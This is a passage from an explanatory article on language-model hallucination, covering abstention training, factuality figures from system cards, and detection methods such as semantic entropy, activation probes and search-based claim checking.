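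Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of such training directly. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. They then trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary problems, rewarding right answers. Every prompt included an invitation to reply "I don't know". After training, the models declined at most 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable sets, and usually 2% or less. In some cases, the training had cut the refusal rate by more than 80%.

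Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, reversed most of this. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct then declined 90% of the team's unanswerable problems, up from 2%, and 99% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. The same training failed with the smallest model, which declined 1% of the team's unanswerable problems afterward.

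This may not help much with questions about obscure people. The question of where Halina Borek was born has an answer, but the model lacks it. On answerable problems, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received zero reward, so guessing still earned more on average. The model declined 99% of impossible factual questions, but the answerable test questions were all mathematics, so the results don't show whether it also began to decline ordinary factual questions.

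The increase did not persist in later reasoning models. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA's questions, while o4-mini declined 3%. According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively.

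The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. In Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 was still the best of the three. Both sets of figures are secondhand and presumably come from different tests.

### What system cards from 2026 report

Developers describe each major model's safety tests in a published document called a system card. System cards are the most direct source for a developer's own factuality results, but the figures are hard to compare.

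OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favor a new model. If the flagged answers came from its predecessor, the set includes the predecessor's known failures but leaves out questions that only the new model would get wrong.

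OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores probably measure how often the models misstate their own capabilities, rather than how often they make false statements about the world. The page lists the benchmark under alignment and describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is about the ratio of the two scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra's score changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of the launch. OpenAI described the changes on the page as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions.

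OpenAI reports some of its other results only in relative terms. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could be a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge in several languages. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were right, it got about 33% of all questions right, and about 27% of its definite answers were wrong. Its wrong-answer rate was the lowest of the models compared, largely because it abstained on more than half the test. The notes also report that it rejected false premises in 80.0% of cases, against 76.0%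 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, made far more definite statements on AA-Omniscience, so Mythos Preview's caution can't be assumed to hold for Anthropic's later models.

Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models on AA-Omniscience, but the scores don't show how Google achieved them. Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer definite answers than Fable 5.1. A reward like that of Wei and colleagues would produce this pattern, as would "I don't know" labels in supervised fine-tuning or a confidence threshold that the software applies after training. Identifying which of these, if any, explains the low rates would require Google's account of its training.

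## Catching false statements before a reader relies on them

A model trained to abstain still makes some false statements, so its answers need checking. Often the reader is the only one checking them and has only the fluent text to go on.

### Why readers miss errors

Users who notice a false statement often do so because the answer looks bad. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. Neither would reveal a wrong birthday in a well-written biography. The survey also leaves out errors that participants didn't notice, and one wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

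Expert readers miss errors too. Most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from bioRxiv preprints remained after peer review, probably because reviewers seldom look up every reference.

A general warning may not help much either. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 508 people assess a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found it or how credible they found the information. Such a disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so even a reader who takes it seriously doesn't know which ones to check. Automatic methods try to identify the doubtful sentences.

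### Comparing several answers

Asking a model the same question many times can help diagnose an error, and software can do this for every answer. The consistency method in Kalai and colleagues' experiment compared two answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to whole passages. Its program generates a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. A language model then checks whether each of the 20 passages supports each sentence in the main passage. A sentence's score is the share of the 20 passages that don't support it. If the main passage says that Halina Borek was born in Warsaw and 12 of the 20 others don't support this, the score is 0.6.

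The team tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over all levels of strictness, SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities. It did less well at finding the completely wrong sentences in passages that were only partly made up, where its flags were right 53.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for random flags. Text from current models is more like these mixed passages, since most of its sentences are true.

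Checking a passage meant generating 20 more and, at an average of eight sentences per passage, making about 160 judgements. Using four extra passages instead of 20 avoided most of this work and lowered the correlation between the program's and people's ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the extra passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. A good source is therefore a better check than the model's agreement with itself, but many subjects have no Wikipedia article.

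For short answers, the main difficulty is that the same answer can have many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. The program then computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups:

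SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question, and the sum covers every meaning c that appears among the samples. P(c | x) is the combined probability of the sampled answers with meaning c, rescaled so that the total over all meanings is 1. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, P(c | x) is the share of samples with meaning c, and this version performs about as well. Suppose a model answers the question "Where was Halina Borek born?" ten times.

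| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | "Warsaw" four times, "She was born in Warsaw" twice | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Kraków | "Kraków" twice, "Borek was born in Kraków" once | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Radom | "In Radom" once | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If the program compared wordings instead of meanings, ten different ways of saying "Warsaw" would also score 2.30. A developer who flags everything above 0.5 would flag this question. Because the score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, the flag would appear even if the user received the correct answer, "Radom".

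Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models, including Llama 2, and found an average score of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping the answers scored 0.69. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true scored 0.70. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, but it takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus the computation to compare the sampled answers.

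The program can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

Checking a biography takes more steps, because two versions may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

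### Errors the model repeats every time

If a model answers "Gdańsk" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether or not the answer is true. No threshold can separate a false answer that the model gives every time from a correct one that it gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed the method for arbitrary errors, not learned misconceptions. A model makes an arbitrary error when, for example, it names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in one sample and incorrectly in the next.

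Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested several detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied in meaning. The table shows ranges of AUROC scores across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

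| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and usually the worst at detecting repeated ones. Part of that drop follows from how the repeated errors were defined, because the researchers selected them for having no variation. Some correct answers vary a little, so they look more suspicious than the repeated errors, which is how a detector can score below chance. The classifiers' scores fell less, but the table shows classifiers trained and tested on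 the same set of questions. Those trained on the other set scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

As Qwen and Llama models grew to about 70 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much less frequent, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If the same is true of today's much larger models, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of their errors than it did in 2024. Consistency checks also did poorly on Hu and colleagues' pairs of similar scientists, so entity confusion may often produce self-consistent errors.

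A second model helps because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated an error every time. The Llama model is five times the size and could probably answer many of these questions correctly, so two equally capable models may share more errors. Still, even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved detection slightly.

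Tan and colleagues combined the two models' internal states, which requires access to both models' weights. A user without that access can ask a chatbot from another developer the same question. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement makes the answer more likely to be right, but both models can repeat the same myth or outdated fact, such as the name of a former mayor, because they train on much the same web text.

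### Detectors that read internal activations

Sampling is too slow for checking a long answer while the model writes it, but a detector that reads the model's internal state can run at the same time. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, used to flag names, dates, citations and similar details that the model has invented.

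They first had open models write thousands of long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date in these answers and labelled it as supported or not. The team then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the labels from the writing model's internal state in a late layer:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state at one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability p. The score for a name or date is the highest p among its tokens. The highest is more useful than the average because only some of the tokens may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

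For a stronger version of the detector, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty during training to keep the changes small. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns show the share of errors each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct items.

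| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, probe with adapters | Errors caught, semantic entropy | Errors caught, probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 39% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 26% | 71% |
| Short quiz answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 55% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 40% | 65% |

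The probes did better than semantic entropy on every test and, once trained, needed almost no extra computation. They also worked on medical and mathematical answers, which were not in their training data. A probe trained only on quiz answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still produce more false alarms than correct flags in ordinary use. If an ordinary answer contained 100 names and dates, 10 of them false, the probe with adapters would flag about 7 of the false ones and 9 of the correct ones, so about 9 of its 16 flags would be false alarms. The test answers probably contained more invented details than ordinary answers do, because the prompts asked the models for as many specific details as possible. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) raises a similar objection to tests that instruct a model to hallucinate,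 because the resulting errors differ from those in real conversations.

The researchers also used the probe to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain on some SimpleQA questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing wrong answers meaningfully also removed about half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

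The probe detects invented details, so it can miss a false connection between real ones. The sentence "Halina Borek played in the Warsaw Philharmonic" names a real orchestra and, if the violinist is well known, a familiar person. It is false only because the text is about the schoolteacher, not the violinist. The probe catches some of these errors because the labelling program sometimes marked a whole phrase as false when it couldn't trace the error to a single name.

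The detector needs a model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots can't see. But a probe trained on one model also works on another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal score. Someone could therefore run a commercial chatbot's answer through an open model and read the open model's states instead. All five models in the study were open, and the probes did worse on text from the larger ones, perhaps because smaller models encode too little of the knowledge needed to check it. Text from a current flagship model would probably be even harder to check.

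### Changing how the model picks tokens

Some methods use the same internal information to prevent errors instead of flagging them. DoLa, published in 2023, compares the final layer's token probabilities with those an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has risen by the largest factor. The idea is that early layers supply plausible words and later layers add specific facts. Suppose "Warsaw" rises from 0.30 in the earlier layer to 0.40 in the final one, and "Radom" rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Ordinary decoding favours "Warsaw", but DoLa picks "Radom" because its probability has risen tenfold. To avoid absurd choices, DoLa considers only tokens with a reasonable probability in the final layer.

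DoLa requires access to the weights but no extra samples, and adds little computation. Zhang and colleagues' CoDA, which compares predictions with and without part of the question, has to run the model again. Neither can supply a fact that the weights don't contain, and DoLa could even reinforce a strong false association that forms in the later layers. The original tests of DoLa used Meta's first LLaMA models, and CoDA's gain was on Llama 2, so these results don't show that either method would help a current model.

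### Checking each claim against search results

Programs such as SAFE, from 2024, check an answer against the web, whereas the methods above rely only on language models. They split the answer into claims, as FActScore does, then search the web for each claim and have a language model judge whether the results support it. They can therefore catch an error that every model repeats, and they work on text from any source because they need no access to the model that wrote it.

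They are expensive, however. VeriScore, another program from 2024, calls a model once per sentence to split it into claims and once per claim to judge it. An answer of ten sentences with four claims each would therefore take at least 50 calls and about 40 searches. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a model trained to split and judge in a single call, with one search per sentence, so the same answer would take one call and ten searches. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of Wikipedia. Across answers, its count of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation was only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a checker is meant to find.

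Splitting sentences also causes errors. A program might reduce "According to a former pupil, Borek left Radom in 1951" to "Borek left Radom in 1951", which is a stronger claim, or to "Borek had a former pupil", which isn't worth checking. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps most sentences whole. Its program draws a graph for each sentence, with people, places, dates and other things as points, and lines between those the sentence connects. If every point can be reached from every other in at most three steps, the program checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, it checks each link using the full sentence as context, and searches again only for the parts that remain uncertain.

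The test of ElementCheck used 5,020 sentences from 380 model-written answers, matched to claims that people had already checked. Averaged over five underlying language models, ElementCheck scored higher than the other programs, at a favourable cost. Most sentences were simple, which explains the savings. Among the graphs with all points linked, 88.6% were within the three-step limit.

Even with search, the judgements are often wrong. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling program, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The program found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details left unchanged. Newer models may do better.

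Search-based checks can also make mistakes. If no web page mentions where Halina Borek was born, the program can't confirm a true statement about her birthplace. ElementCheck can then return "not enough information", but the main experiment counted such claims, along with refuted ones, as "not supported". A program may also accept a false claim because a web page makes the same mistake or, like FActScore, because the claim is true of someone else with the same name. Checking whole sentences would help with shared names only when the details that distinguish the two people appear in the same sentence.

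A developer can combine the methods by first running a detector that takes little compute, then searching only for the details it flags. The table applies the published rates to the earlier example of an answer with 100 names and dates, 10 of them false. The calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently.

| Check | Details searched | False details flagged, of 10 | Correct details flagged, of 90 |
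|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with adapters | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Search | 100 | 8 | 14 |
| Probe, then search on what it flags | 16 | 6 | 1 |

The combination misses two more false details than searching for everything, but it needs about a sixth of the searches and raises far fewer false alarms. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the probe learned from labels produced by this same kind of search, so the probe and the search are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A developer could also skip the probe and always search for details where an error would do serious harm, such as a criminal conviction or a drug dose.
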